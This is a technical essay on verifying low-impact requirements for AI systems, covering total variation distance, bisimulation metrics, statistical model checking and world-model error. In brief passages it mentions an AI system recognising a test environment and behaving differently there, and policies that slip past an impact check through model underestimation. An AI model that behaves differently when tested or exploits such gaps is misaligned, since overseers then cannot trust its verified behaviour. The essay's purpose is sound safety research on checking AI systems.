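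Checking is decidable for this fragment if every state has its own label and the environment has the cascade property. The upper bound on the algorithm's memory is a tower of exponentials, whose height grows with the number of alternations between "> 0" and "= 1" and by two more for every "until". "Eventually" is a form of "until", so the bound for a formula containing a single "eventually" has three levels. If the model and formula have a combined size of 4 and the base is 2, the bound is 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

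## How hard is it to bound the difference between two whole distributions of futures?

A limit on the probability that the vase breaks protects only the vase. The broadest low-impact requirement is that, with the AI system on, the probability of every event stays within ε of its probability under the baseline. An event can be any set of traces, from "the vase breaks" to "the door opens at steps 3, 5 and 8 and at no other step".

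### One number for every event

This requirement puts a limit on the total variation distance, a standard measure in probability theory:

d(π₁, π₂) = the largest value of | π₁(E) − π₂(E) | over all events E

Here π₁ is the distribution over traces with the AI system on, and π₂ is the distribution under the baseline. For finite traces, the distance is also half the sum of |π₁(w) − π₂(w)| over all traces w. The event with the largest difference consists of all traces that are at least as likely under π₁ as under π₂. Unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over single cells, the distance also captures a change made up of small differences across many outcomes.

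The distance depends heavily on what the labels record. Suppose the cat is equally likely to jump either way and the robot moves the vase. If the labels record only whether the vase is broken, the distance is 0. If they also record which way the cat jumped, the distance is 1, because the two worlds have no complete trace in common.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, explain the distance d between the two distributions in terms of what an observer could guess. If a secret fair coin toss chooses between the two worlds and the observer sees one trace, the best possible guess about which world it came from is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. With a tolerance of 0.05, nobody could use the recorded features to guess whether the AI system was on with more than 52.5% accuracy.

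Without a deadline, the requirement is very strict. Suppose the cat naps on the sofa each day with probability 0.5, independently of other days, and the robot's presence raises this to 0.501. Over 10,000 days the distance is about 0.08, and over a million days it is about 0.68. Over an infinite trace it is 1, because we can tell the two worlds apart by the long-run share of days with a nap. Even a slight effect can therefore violate the requirement at every tolerance below 1 if it repeats forever.

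### Zero, one and everything between

Once both policies are fixed, each world is a Markov chain with labels on its states, and an observer sees only the labels. Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the total variation distance between two such chains is exactly 0, and likewise whether it is exactly 1.

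Linear algebra is enough to check whether the difference is exactly 0. If the two Markov chains have n states in total and give every label sequence of length 2n the same probability, they also agree on all longer sequences.

To decide whether the distance is 1, the algorithm checks whether the observer could remain uncertain forever. The distance is below 1 exactly when, after some finite label sequence, part of the probability in one chain and part of the probability in the other give the same distribution over future labels. The algorithm finds all pairs of states that the two chains can occupy after the same label sequence, then solves one linear program per state.

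Values in between are harder. Suppose that each evening the cat sits on the left shelf with probability 1/2, sits on the right shelf with probability 1/4, or goes away for good with probability 1/4, and the robot's presence swaps the probabilities for left and right. Chen and Kiefer analyse a chain of this form. The distance is √2/4, about 0.354, which is irrational although every probability in the model is a simple fraction. The event with the largest difference is that the cat sat on the left at least as often as on the right before it went away. No LTL formula can express this event, because checking it requires counting without limit.

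In 2014 Chen and Kiefer left open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance exceeds a given threshold. Kiefer's *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proved that no algorithm can. The proof again uses the random machine that reads a list of letters, for which it is undecidable whether some list makes it accept with probability above 1/2.

Kiefer builds two chains that print random letters with the same probabilities and then stop. The first chain ends by printing "blank" or "accept", each with probability 1/2. The second feeds each letter to the machine as it prints it, then ends by printing "accept" if the machine's final state is accepting and "reject" otherwise. The second chain is more likely than the first to print a given list of letters followed by "accept" if and only if the machine accepts that list with probability above 1/2.

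The event "the printout ends in blank or accept" always happens in the first chain, and its probability in the second is easy to calculate, so we know the difference between the two probabilities. If no list makes the machine accept with probability above 1/2, no event has a larger difference, and the distance equals this known number. If some list does, removing its "accept" printout from the event makes the difference larger. Deciding whether the distance exceeds the known number would therefore decide whether such a list exists.

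The hardness proof needs labels that hide the machine's state. The observer sees only the labels, so the probability of a trace is a sum over all the paths that could have produced it. If the labels reveal every state, each trace corresponds to a single path, and Kiefer knew of no proof that approximating the distance is hard for such chains. But revealing every state also makes the requirement stricter, because it then compares everything about the state.

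### How much the undecidability matters

The requirement fails exactly if d > ε, which Kiefer proved undecidable. (Whether an algorithm can decide d ≥ ε remained open.) However, Chen and Kiefer give two sequences of computable numbers that approach d, one from below and one from above. If d > ε, the lower sequence eventually exceeds ε, and if d < ε, the upper sequence eventually falls below it. The procedure runs forever only if d = ε, as in Kiefer's construction when no list beats 1/2. A designer who accepts an approximate answer can always compute d to within 0.001.

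Approximating the distance can take a very long time. Computing the lower bound after k steps requires the probability of every label sequence of length k, and with a single yes-or-no feature there are about 10^30 sequences of length 100. Kiefer proves that approximation is #P-hard, even for chains without loops. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is thought to be much harder than deciding whether one exists, as in NP. For chains that eventually stop, approximation is in PSPACE. Kiefer did not know whether this is also true for chains that run forever.

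The hardness result concerns high precision, but a tolerance for impact needs only about two digits. Kiefer also describes a sampling method for chains without loops, which covers any requirement with a deadline. The method samples runs from each chain and calculates how likely each run is under both. For each chain, it then finds the fraction of sampled runs that are likelier under the other chain, counting ties for only one of the chains. These two fractions give the distance. By his formula, about 120,000 runs from each chain give the distance to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. Each further decimal digit multiplies the number of runs by 100. The method needs both models, since logs alone do not contain the probabilities.

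The results above are for two fixed policies. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Kiefer and Tang, 2020) lets the policy vary. Its results apply to impact if a copy of the world in which the AI system can act is placed next to one in which it can only do nothing. A polynomial-time algorithm then decides whether some memoryless policy changes the distribution of label sequences at all. The proof also shows that if a policy that changes from step to step makes a difference, some deterministic memoryless policy does too. The same holds for policies with unlimited memory, because for any one label sequence, some policy that changes from step to step gives it the same probability. Memory therefore doesn't help an AI system evade the check when the tolerance is zero and every event is covered.

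Deciding whether the AI system could achieve zero impact is harder. For memoryless policies, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE. Kiefer and Tang cite a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an MDP can exactly imitate a given Markov chain when policies can use memory.

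### Any pairing gives a bound

A designer who only needs an upper bound can get one by pairing the two random runs. By the coupling inequality, the distance is at most the probability p that the paired runs differ, whichever pairing the designer chooses. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs differ, so its two probabilities can't be more than p apart.

A pairing can give a valid bound even if it misdescribes how the world works. If a cat breaks the vase and the labels show only "broken", a designer may pair the runs as though a passing lorry had broken it. The paired runs then never differ, which proves that the distance is 0. Pairing them by the cat's jump gives a bound of 1, which is true but useless. Here the choice of pairing affects only how tight the bound is.

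*On maximal agreement couplings* (Völlering, 2016) proves that a single pairing of runs can give the exact distance at every time step. Under this pairing, the probability that the runs have differed by step t equals the distance between the distributions of everything up to step t. The pairing keeps the runs identical for as long as possible by having both follow each possible beginning with the smaller of its two probabilities. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) uses such a pairing to measure how long a model of a dying population stays identical to a simpler substitute. Computing the best pairing for a general model is as hard as computing the distance, because the pairing must depend on the whole label history.

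Designers can instead pair the runs one step at a time. Suppose two runs that have agreed so far separate with probability at most 0.01 at the next step. They then stay together for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the distance between the two distributions is at most about 0.63. To get a bound of 0.05 over 100 steps, the designer has to keep the probability of separation to about 0.0005 per step.

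Bian and Abate prove the general form of this bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^k after k steps, for states that are "ε-bisimilar". Two states are ε-bisimilar if they have the same label and, for any set of states, the probability that one moves into the set is at most ε higher than the probability that the other moves into states ε-bisimilar to those in the set. No smaller bound holds in general. If a robot knocks over a vase with probability 0.01 at each step and the vase would otherwise stay whole, the probability that the vase is broken after 100 steps is 0.63.

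An algorithm can find all ε-bisimilar pairs among n states in time proportional to n^7, and n^7 is 10^14 for a hundred states. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) bounds the difference in the probability of reaching one particular state by using the expected number of steps until it is decided whether the run reaches that state, in place of the number of steps.

The bound is loose when small differences partly cancel. For the napping cat, the best step-by-step pairing separates the runs with probability 0.001 a day. Over 10,000 days this gives a bound of 0.99995, but the true distance is 0.08.

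### The bisimilarity pseudometric

The bisimilarity pseudometric is the best bound that step-by-step pairing can give without a deadline. For two states s and t,

d_b(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels; otherwise, the smallest expected value of d_b(s′, t′) over all pairings of the next states s′ and t′

The pseudometric is the smallest function that satisfies this. It equals the lowest probability that the labels ever differ when a fixed rule picks the pairing of next states from the two current states. It is a "pseudo" metric because two different states can be at distance 0. An algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, and Chen and Kiefer cite a proof that it is never smaller than the total variation distance.

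The pseudometric can differ from the total variation distance by almost 1, the largest difference possible. Suppose a cat walks to the middle of the room and jumps onto one of a hundred cushions, each equally likely. With the robot off, the cat chooses a cushion when it jumps. With the robot on, the cat chooses before it starts walking, and no label shows the choice. The traces have the same distribution in both worlds, so the total variation distance is 0. But when the cat reaches the middle, a step-by-step pairing has to match an undecided cat with one that has already chosen, and the two jump onto different cushions with probability 0.99. The pseudometric is therefore 0.99. Bian and Abate give the version with two outcomes, where the pseudometric is 0.5.

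That alarm is sometimes justified, because another robot might read the choice from the cat's ears. A designer can cover such cases by adding the ears to the labels.

Discounting makes the pseudometric less sensitive to slight effects that go on forever. *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains* (2018) describes a version that multiplies the expected distance by a factor λ at every step. For the napping cat, the undiscounted distance is 1, and with λ = 0.99 it is about 0.09. Discounting also shrinks the distance for delayed disasters. If a vase is certain to break at step 500 and would otherwise never break, the distance is 0.007.

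Without a discount, tiny errors in a model can change the distance a great deal. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) studies how the pseudometric responds to small changes in transition probabilities. For the napping cat, changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the distance from 0 to 1. A deadline limits the effect of such errors. A lemma in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) implies that if two distributions each shift slightly, some new pairing differs from the old one by at most the sum of the shifts. So if each transition distribution in a model is wrong by at most 0.001, two runs that never separate in the model separate in reality with probability at most 0.002 per step, or about 0.18 over 100 steps.

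### Comparing one moment at a time

A designer might ask for less, namely that at every time step t

| P(broken at step t, AI system on) − P(broken at step t, baseline) | ≤ ε

The napping cat now passes forever at a tolerance of 0.001. The table compares it with the robot that has a 0.01 probability of knocking over the vase each day.

| Comparison | Cat naps slightly more often | Robot may knock over the vase |
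|---|---|---|
| Largest gap on any one day, first 100 days | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Any event, first 100 days | 0.008 | 0.63 |
| Bound from step-by-step pairing, first 100 days | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Any event, no deadline | 1 | 1 |

However, the requirement ignores how the days are connected. Suppose the power fails each night with probability 0.01, independently of other nights. An AI system changes this so that, with probability 0.01, there is a permanent blackout, and otherwise the power never fails. The probability of failure on any single night is still 0.01, so the requirement holds at zero tolerance, even though the total variation distance between the two distributions over 30 nights is 0.26.

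Checking even this weaker requirement leads to an unsolved problem in number theory. In a Markov chain with k states, the probability of being in a given state follows a linear recurrence, in which each value is a fixed combination of the k values before it. If a lamp changes between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step, its probability pₙ of being on at step n satisfies pₙ₊₂ = 1.8pₙ₊₁ − 0.8pₙ. The gap between two chains' probabilities also follows a linear recurrence, as do ε minus the gap and ε plus the gap. The requirement holds if neither of these last two sequences ever becomes negative. Deciding whether a linear recurrence ever becomes negative is the Positivity problem.

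According to *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2023), deciding whether the probability of being in a given state at step n ever crosses a threshold is equivalent to Positivity. This holds even for ergodic chains, in which every state can reach every other and the probabilities converge. If the baseline keeps a lamp off forever, checking the low-impact requirement for the lamp means deciding whether the probability that it is on ever crosses the threshold ε.

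Nobody knows whether Positivity is decidable. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) notes that algorithms exist for recurrences of low order, but that one for order 6 would already be a major breakthrough in Diophantine approximation, the study of how closely fractions can approach other numbers. The two problems are connected because a sequence can oscillate as it approaches its limit, with a period that never lines up with the steps. Whether any step lands close enough to a peak to cross the threshold then depends on how closely multiples of an irrational number come to whole numbers.

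A designer who tolerates temporary changes might ask instead whether the world ever returns to a given distribution over states, such as the one it would have settled into under the baseline. Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, point out that deciding whether a system can reach a target distribution is far harder than deciding whether it can reach a target state, which takes polynomial time. Even for Markov chains, it is as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a linear recurrence ever equals zero and has also been open for decades.

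Most cases are still easy when the requirement must hold at every time step. If the gap in an ergodic model settles below the tolerance ε, a program can calculate a step after which it stays there and check the earlier steps one by one. If the gap settles above ε, the program finds a violation. Only a gap that settles exactly at ε is hard, and changing ε slightly avoids the problem. If the feature is irreversible damage that never happens under the baseline, its probability never falls, so the program only has to compare ε with the probability that the damage ever happens.

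## What can be checked on large or learned world models?

The algorithms for Markov chains and MDPs need a model's states and transition probabilities. A learned world model often provides neither. It may be a neural network that takes a state and an action and samples a next state, and the designer can only run it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety they would offer, and put such a black-box simulator just above having no world model. The designer can still estimate how much an AI system changes the probability of an event by running the simulator.

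### Simulating both worlds

The designer sets a deadline, say 100 steps, and runs the model many times with the AI system's policy and many times with the baseline policy. The estimated impact is the difference between the shares of runs in which the vase breaks by the deadline. Because the runs are random, the estimate has an error bound α and a confidence level. At 99% confidence, it is off by more than α with probability at most 1%.

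Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs for estimating one probability:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2α²)

where δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a model with seven states and one with more states than atoms in the universe need the same number of runs. The time per run does matter. If a learned simulator takes one second per run, 26,500 runs take more than seven hours, one at a time.

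Estimating a difference between two probabilities takes more runs, because the errors can add up. To estimate each probability to within 0.005, with at most a 0.005 chance of a larger error, the designer needs about 120,000 runs per policy. With a tolerance of 0.05, an estimated difference of at most 0.04 then supports the requirement, and one above 0.06 refutes it. For anything in between, the designer needs more runs.

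### The same seed for both runs

A simulator takes its chance events from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Reusing the seed gives the acting run and the baseline run the same luck, as shared noise does in a structural causal model. The choice of pairing cannot bias the estimate here, but it does change the variance:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

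X is 1 if the vase breaks in the acting run and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for the baseline run. Their covariance is positive if the vase tends to break in both runs or in neither.

Suppose the cat breaks the vase half the time whatever the robot does, and the robot independently knocks it over in 2% of runs. The probability of breakage is 0.51 with the robot on and 0.50 with it off. If the two runs are independent, the variance of the difference in breakage, X − Y, is about 0.5. If they share a random seed, so that the cat behaves the same way in both, the outcomes differ only when the robot knocks over a vase the cat would have left intact. This happens in 1% of pairs, and the variance is about 0.01. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 500,000 independent pairs but only 9,900 pairs with shared seeds.

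Hoeffding's inequality does not reflect this saving because it uses only the range of possible values. For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, it requires about 106,000 pairs with or without shared seeds. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and requires about 1,800 pairs with shared seeds, provided the designer already has a bound on the variance. Estimating the variance from the runs themselves takes somewhat more pairs.

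Shared seeds can also increase the variance. If the robot moves the vase to the other shelf and the cat makes the same jump in both runs, the outcomes differ in every pair, half the time in each direction. The variance of the difference is then 1, compared with 0.5 for independent runs, so the designer needs twice as many pairs for the same precision.

The two runs also have to use the same random numbers for the same chance events. If the robot in one run uses an extra random number to choose a route, the cat in that run gets a different number from the one it gets in the other. Giving each source of chance its own generator prevents this. The problem is harder to prevent in a learned simulator that produces the whole next state from one batch of noise, because the same noise may have unrelated effects once the two states differ.

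### Rare accidents and untested policies

Suppose the designer wants to show that the probability of a house fire is below one in a million. At 99% confidence, this takes about 4.6 million runs without a fire, or 53 days at one second per run. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers. The designer simulates a version of the model in which fires are more common and gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. The designer needs the probability of each run under both versions, which a black-box simulator may not provide, and some idea of how fires start.

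Sampling also covers only the policies that the designer simulates. A system with unlimited memory has infinitely many policies, and testing some does not show what the others would do. A designer can train an agent to look for a harmful policy, but one may exist even if the agent finds none. Testing a million policies at 99% confidence each could also produce 10,000 wrong verdicts, but making each test reliable enough to prevent this takes only about 3.6 times as many runs per policy.

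Even for one AI system, the simulated behaviour has to match the behaviour after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it is difficult to rule out through testing that a system recognises features of the test environment and behaves differently there.

### Averages and extremes over runs

Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, extend sampling to a larger class of requirements. Their logic, QHL (Quantitative Hyper-Logic), replaces "for every run" and "there is a run" with the average, maximum or minimum of a quantity over runs. The average is written E. In simplified notation, a low-impact requirement is

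| E(π with robot on) broken(π) − E(π′ with robot off) broken(π′) | ≤ ε

Ahmadian and Torfah do not discuss AI impact, but one of their tests has this form. It compares the probabilities that a chat server's login code finishes within k steps under two different secret keys. Their tool, SVHyper, used 203,008 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and took 10 to 17 seconds. It estimated differences of 0.173, 0.248 and 0.011 for 50, 100 and 150 steps, and reported that all three exceeded the limit of 0.01. The third result is doubtful, because an estimate of 0.011 with an error of up to 0.01 is compatible with a true difference of 0.001. A designer who uses the tool to check for low impact should leave a margin for this error.

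A QHL formula can also nest averages inside maxima, for example to find the sequence of environment inputs for which the robot changes the probability of breakage most. DTL can state a similar requirement, but checking it is undecidable when the requirement has no deadline. QHL avoids this by limiting runs to a fixed length and accepting an estimate.

The estimate is guaranteed to lie within α of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The tool divides α and δ among the parts of the formula. It uses Hoeffding's inequality for averages. For a maximum, it fits a curve to how the highest sampled values thin out and extrapolates to the end of the curve.

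Three case studies from security, all at 95% confidence, give an idea of how much work such checks take. The first estimates the chance that an attacker's best single guess matches a user's password. The second estimates how much a chip's power use depends on its secret key, in millivolts, for the worst input. The third estimates the smallest number of people who could have sent a message intercepted in a network that shuffles messages.

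| Case | Permitted error | Runs | Time | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, 10⁴ possibilities | 0.02 | 17 million | 142 s | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| Password, 10¹² possibilities | 0.02 | 37 million | 322 s | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Power use, 4-bit chip | 4 mV | 640,000 | 2 s | 7.22 | 7.0 |
| Power use, 16-bit chip | 4 mV | 341 million | 1,364 s | 21.23 | 22.0 |
| Shuffled messages, batches of 15 | 1.5 people | 21 million | 55 s | 3.97 | 4.0 |

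The jump for the 16-bit chip probably comes from requiring two runs to have the same input. SVHyper does this by running the system and throwing away the runs that don't match. If all 16-bit inputs are equally likely, one run in 65,536 matches. A low-impact requirement that compares runs with the same 20 yes-or-no inputs, again equally likely, would keep about one in a million. If the simulator lets the designer set the inputs directly, no runs have to be thrown away.

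The guarantee for a maximum is weaker than the one for an average, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with a known range, while the extrapolation assumes that extreme values become rarer in a regular way. If the robot is harmless in almost every environment but burns the house down in one in a billion, the sampled values would not reveal that risk.

Requirements with a yes-or-no answer have no tail of values to extrapolate, so SVHyper instead samples until it is confident that the probability of a violation is below its error limit. On a model of a chip-to-chip connection, SVHyper took 90,000 samples with an error limit of 0.05 and reported that an information-flow property held, but the model checker MCHyper found a violation. Ahmadian and Torfah attribute this to the rarity of the violation. Similarly, the inaction requirement could pass even if the robot wrecks the house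 in one run out of a hundred.

The method models the system as a Markov chain, so the AI system's policy is already fixed and QHL has no quantifier over policies. QHL also cannot branch off a new run at some unknown later step, so it cannot express the stepwise requirement in its general form.

### Certificates for pairs of continuous states

When the model's dynamics are available as formulas, a designer can sometimes prove that two runs stay close forever, even if temperatures and positions vary continuously and there are infinitely many pairs of states. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, do this with a function B(x, y) of a pair of states. It must satisfy three conditions:

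- B is at most 0 for every pair in which the two runs can start.
- B is positive for every pair that is too far apart.
- B never rises when both runs take a step.

B then stays at or below 0, so the runs never get too far apart. Suppose a robot airs a room once, which changes the temperature by up to one degree, and the difference between the temperatures x and y in the two runs halves at each step. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, B = (x − y)² − 1 works. It is at most 0 at the start and more than 3 for pairs beyond the tolerance, and each step divides the squared difference by four.

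For polynomial dynamics, a program can search for B. It uses standard optimisation software to try to write expressions for the three conditions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Anand and colleagues applied this method to a vehicle whose starting position must stay secret and to a room with a temperature controller. The computations took about 35 and 19 seconds, but the models have only two variables and one, respectively. If the search fails, the requirement may still hold, and no algorithm can settle every case for continuous systems.

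The third condition can be too strict for proving low impact. In the earlier example of an invariant, equipment that adds or removes up to one degree at every step never pushes the difference past 2 degrees, but no polynomial B can prove this. Once the idle room has settled, the equipment can move the difference from any value below 2 to any other and back. B may not rise in either direction, so it has the same value for all of these differences. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so B cannot be positive for pairs that are too far apart. Requiring only that B not become positive if it was at most 0 before allows B = (x − y)² − 4, but makes the search harder.

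These certificates also treat disturbances as inputs that can take any value in a range, with no probabilities assigned, so a designer cannot use them to permit a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A sampled estimate or a certificate describes the model, which may differ from the world. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within η of the real one in total variation, so no event's probability is off by more than η. Then a simulated run and a real run under the same policy can be paired step by step so that they diverge with probability at most η at each step, and at most Hη over H steps. The model's probability for any event within those steps is therefore off by at most Hη.

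A low-impact requirement compares two probabilities, one with the AI system and one without it. If the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, each probability is off by at most Hη over H steps, so the estimated difference is off by at most 2Hη. With η = 0.0001 and H = 100, that is 0.02. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning for a requirement on single runs, where the possible error is about half as large because only one probability is estimated. If a policy provably meets such a requirement in the model, and η and H are the same as above, the policy meets it in reality with probability at least 0.9999^100, or about 0.99.

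With a tolerance of 0.05, a sampling error of 0.01 and a model error of 0.02, the estimated impact must be 0.02 or less. If η is 0.001, the bound on the model error is 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance, so no number of simulated runs can establish the requirement.

Small values of η are hard to establish from data. Using Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of a single yes-or-no transition to within 0.0001 at 99% confidence takes about 265 million observations of the same action in the same state. Such accuracy usually has to come from knowing how the mechanism works.

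The actual error in the difference is often much smaller than 2Hη, because the two runs share the model's errors, which largely cancel. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the cat breaks the vase, and the true probability is 0.6. The model's probability of a broken vase is then wrong by about 0.1 both with and without the robot. If the robot leaves the vase alone, the difference between the runs is still zero in the model and in reality. If the robot also knocks the vase over in 2% of runs, the difference is 0.010 in the model and 0.008 in reality.

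A worst-case bound cannot assume that model errors cancel in the comparison, because the two policies visit different states. A model learned from records of the house before the robot arrived is probably most accurate in situations that occur without the robot. If the robot puts the vase on a shelf where no vase has ever stood, an error about that shelf affects only one side of the comparison. Errors on the two sides can also have opposite signs, so that they add up instead of cancelling. A designer who searches many policies for one that does the task and passes the check will tend to find policies whose impact the model underestimates.

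The model can give a range instead of a single probability. Suppose the cat breaks the vase with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the checker picks a value separately for each run, even an idle robot can appear to change the probability by up to 0.2. If both runs must use the same value, the difference is zero, but requiring the same value assumes that the robot does not influence the cat.

### What the model leaves out

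Suppose the robot's cleaning spray slowly damages the owner's lungs, and the model has variables for the vase, the cat and the temperature but none for the air or the lungs. The acting run and the baseline run both use this model, so they cannot differ in a variable it omits. The estimated impact on the lungs is therefore zero, no matter how many runs are compared. A small η does not help, because η measures errors only in the variables that the model has.

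A low-impact clause can therefore protect things that the goal omits, but only if the model includes them.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate them, meaning that it allows at least everything that could really happen. They add that the model does not have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. This makes the task much easier for a specification such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees". A clause meant to cover unforeseen side effects makes every effect relevant, so the requirement is about as demanding as it can be.

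Over-approximation does not easily solve this. A designer could make the model sound by adding one variable for everything it leaves out and letting every action change that variable in any way, but then every action would violate the clause. To permit any action, the designer has to know what that action leaves alone, which is the knowledge that was missing.

Critics doubt that adequate models are possible even for narrower purposes. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that accurate data about initial conditions would be very hard to get. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals that rely on detailed biological models. He says that about 40% of RNA is unknown, and that researchers recently found some in the gut that assembles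 itself into rectangles, for reasons nobody really understands.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, it can correctly state that a temperature stays below 50 without predicting its value. According to the post, showing that a virus cannot infect people only requires checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and finding that none lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It depends on knowing which danger to look for and how it works, whereas the appeal of a low-impact clause is that nobody has to list the dangers.

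The post also recommends monitors that compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup policy when the two disagree. A monitor can detect an omitted variable only through its effects on something the monitor measures. If the spray also makes the cat drowsy, the cat's behaviour will soon differ from the predictions, but the damage to the owner's lungs may not show for years.

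Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is reasonable for deliberate harm but much weaker for side effects, because a planner needs to model only what its plan depends on. A machine can reliably level a field without any model of the animals that live there.

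They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. An omission is harder to spot than a wrong number, but an expert who reads the list of variables may notice that the model leaves out the air. A black-box simulator has no such list, so an auditable model may be better for a low-impact clause even if its predictions are somewhat less accurate.

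The post defends guaranteed safe AI only in fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. It also proposes verifying a system for only a few steps at a time and checking that a backup controller could still recover afterwards. A short horizon reduces the error from the model, since 2Hη is only 0.004 for two steps at η = 0.001. But a comparison over two steps misses delayed damage, and the recovery check considers only the variables in the model. In an electrical grid, engineers can list the voltages, loads and temperatures that matter, and a low-impact clause over that list is realistic, though it would not protect anything they left out.
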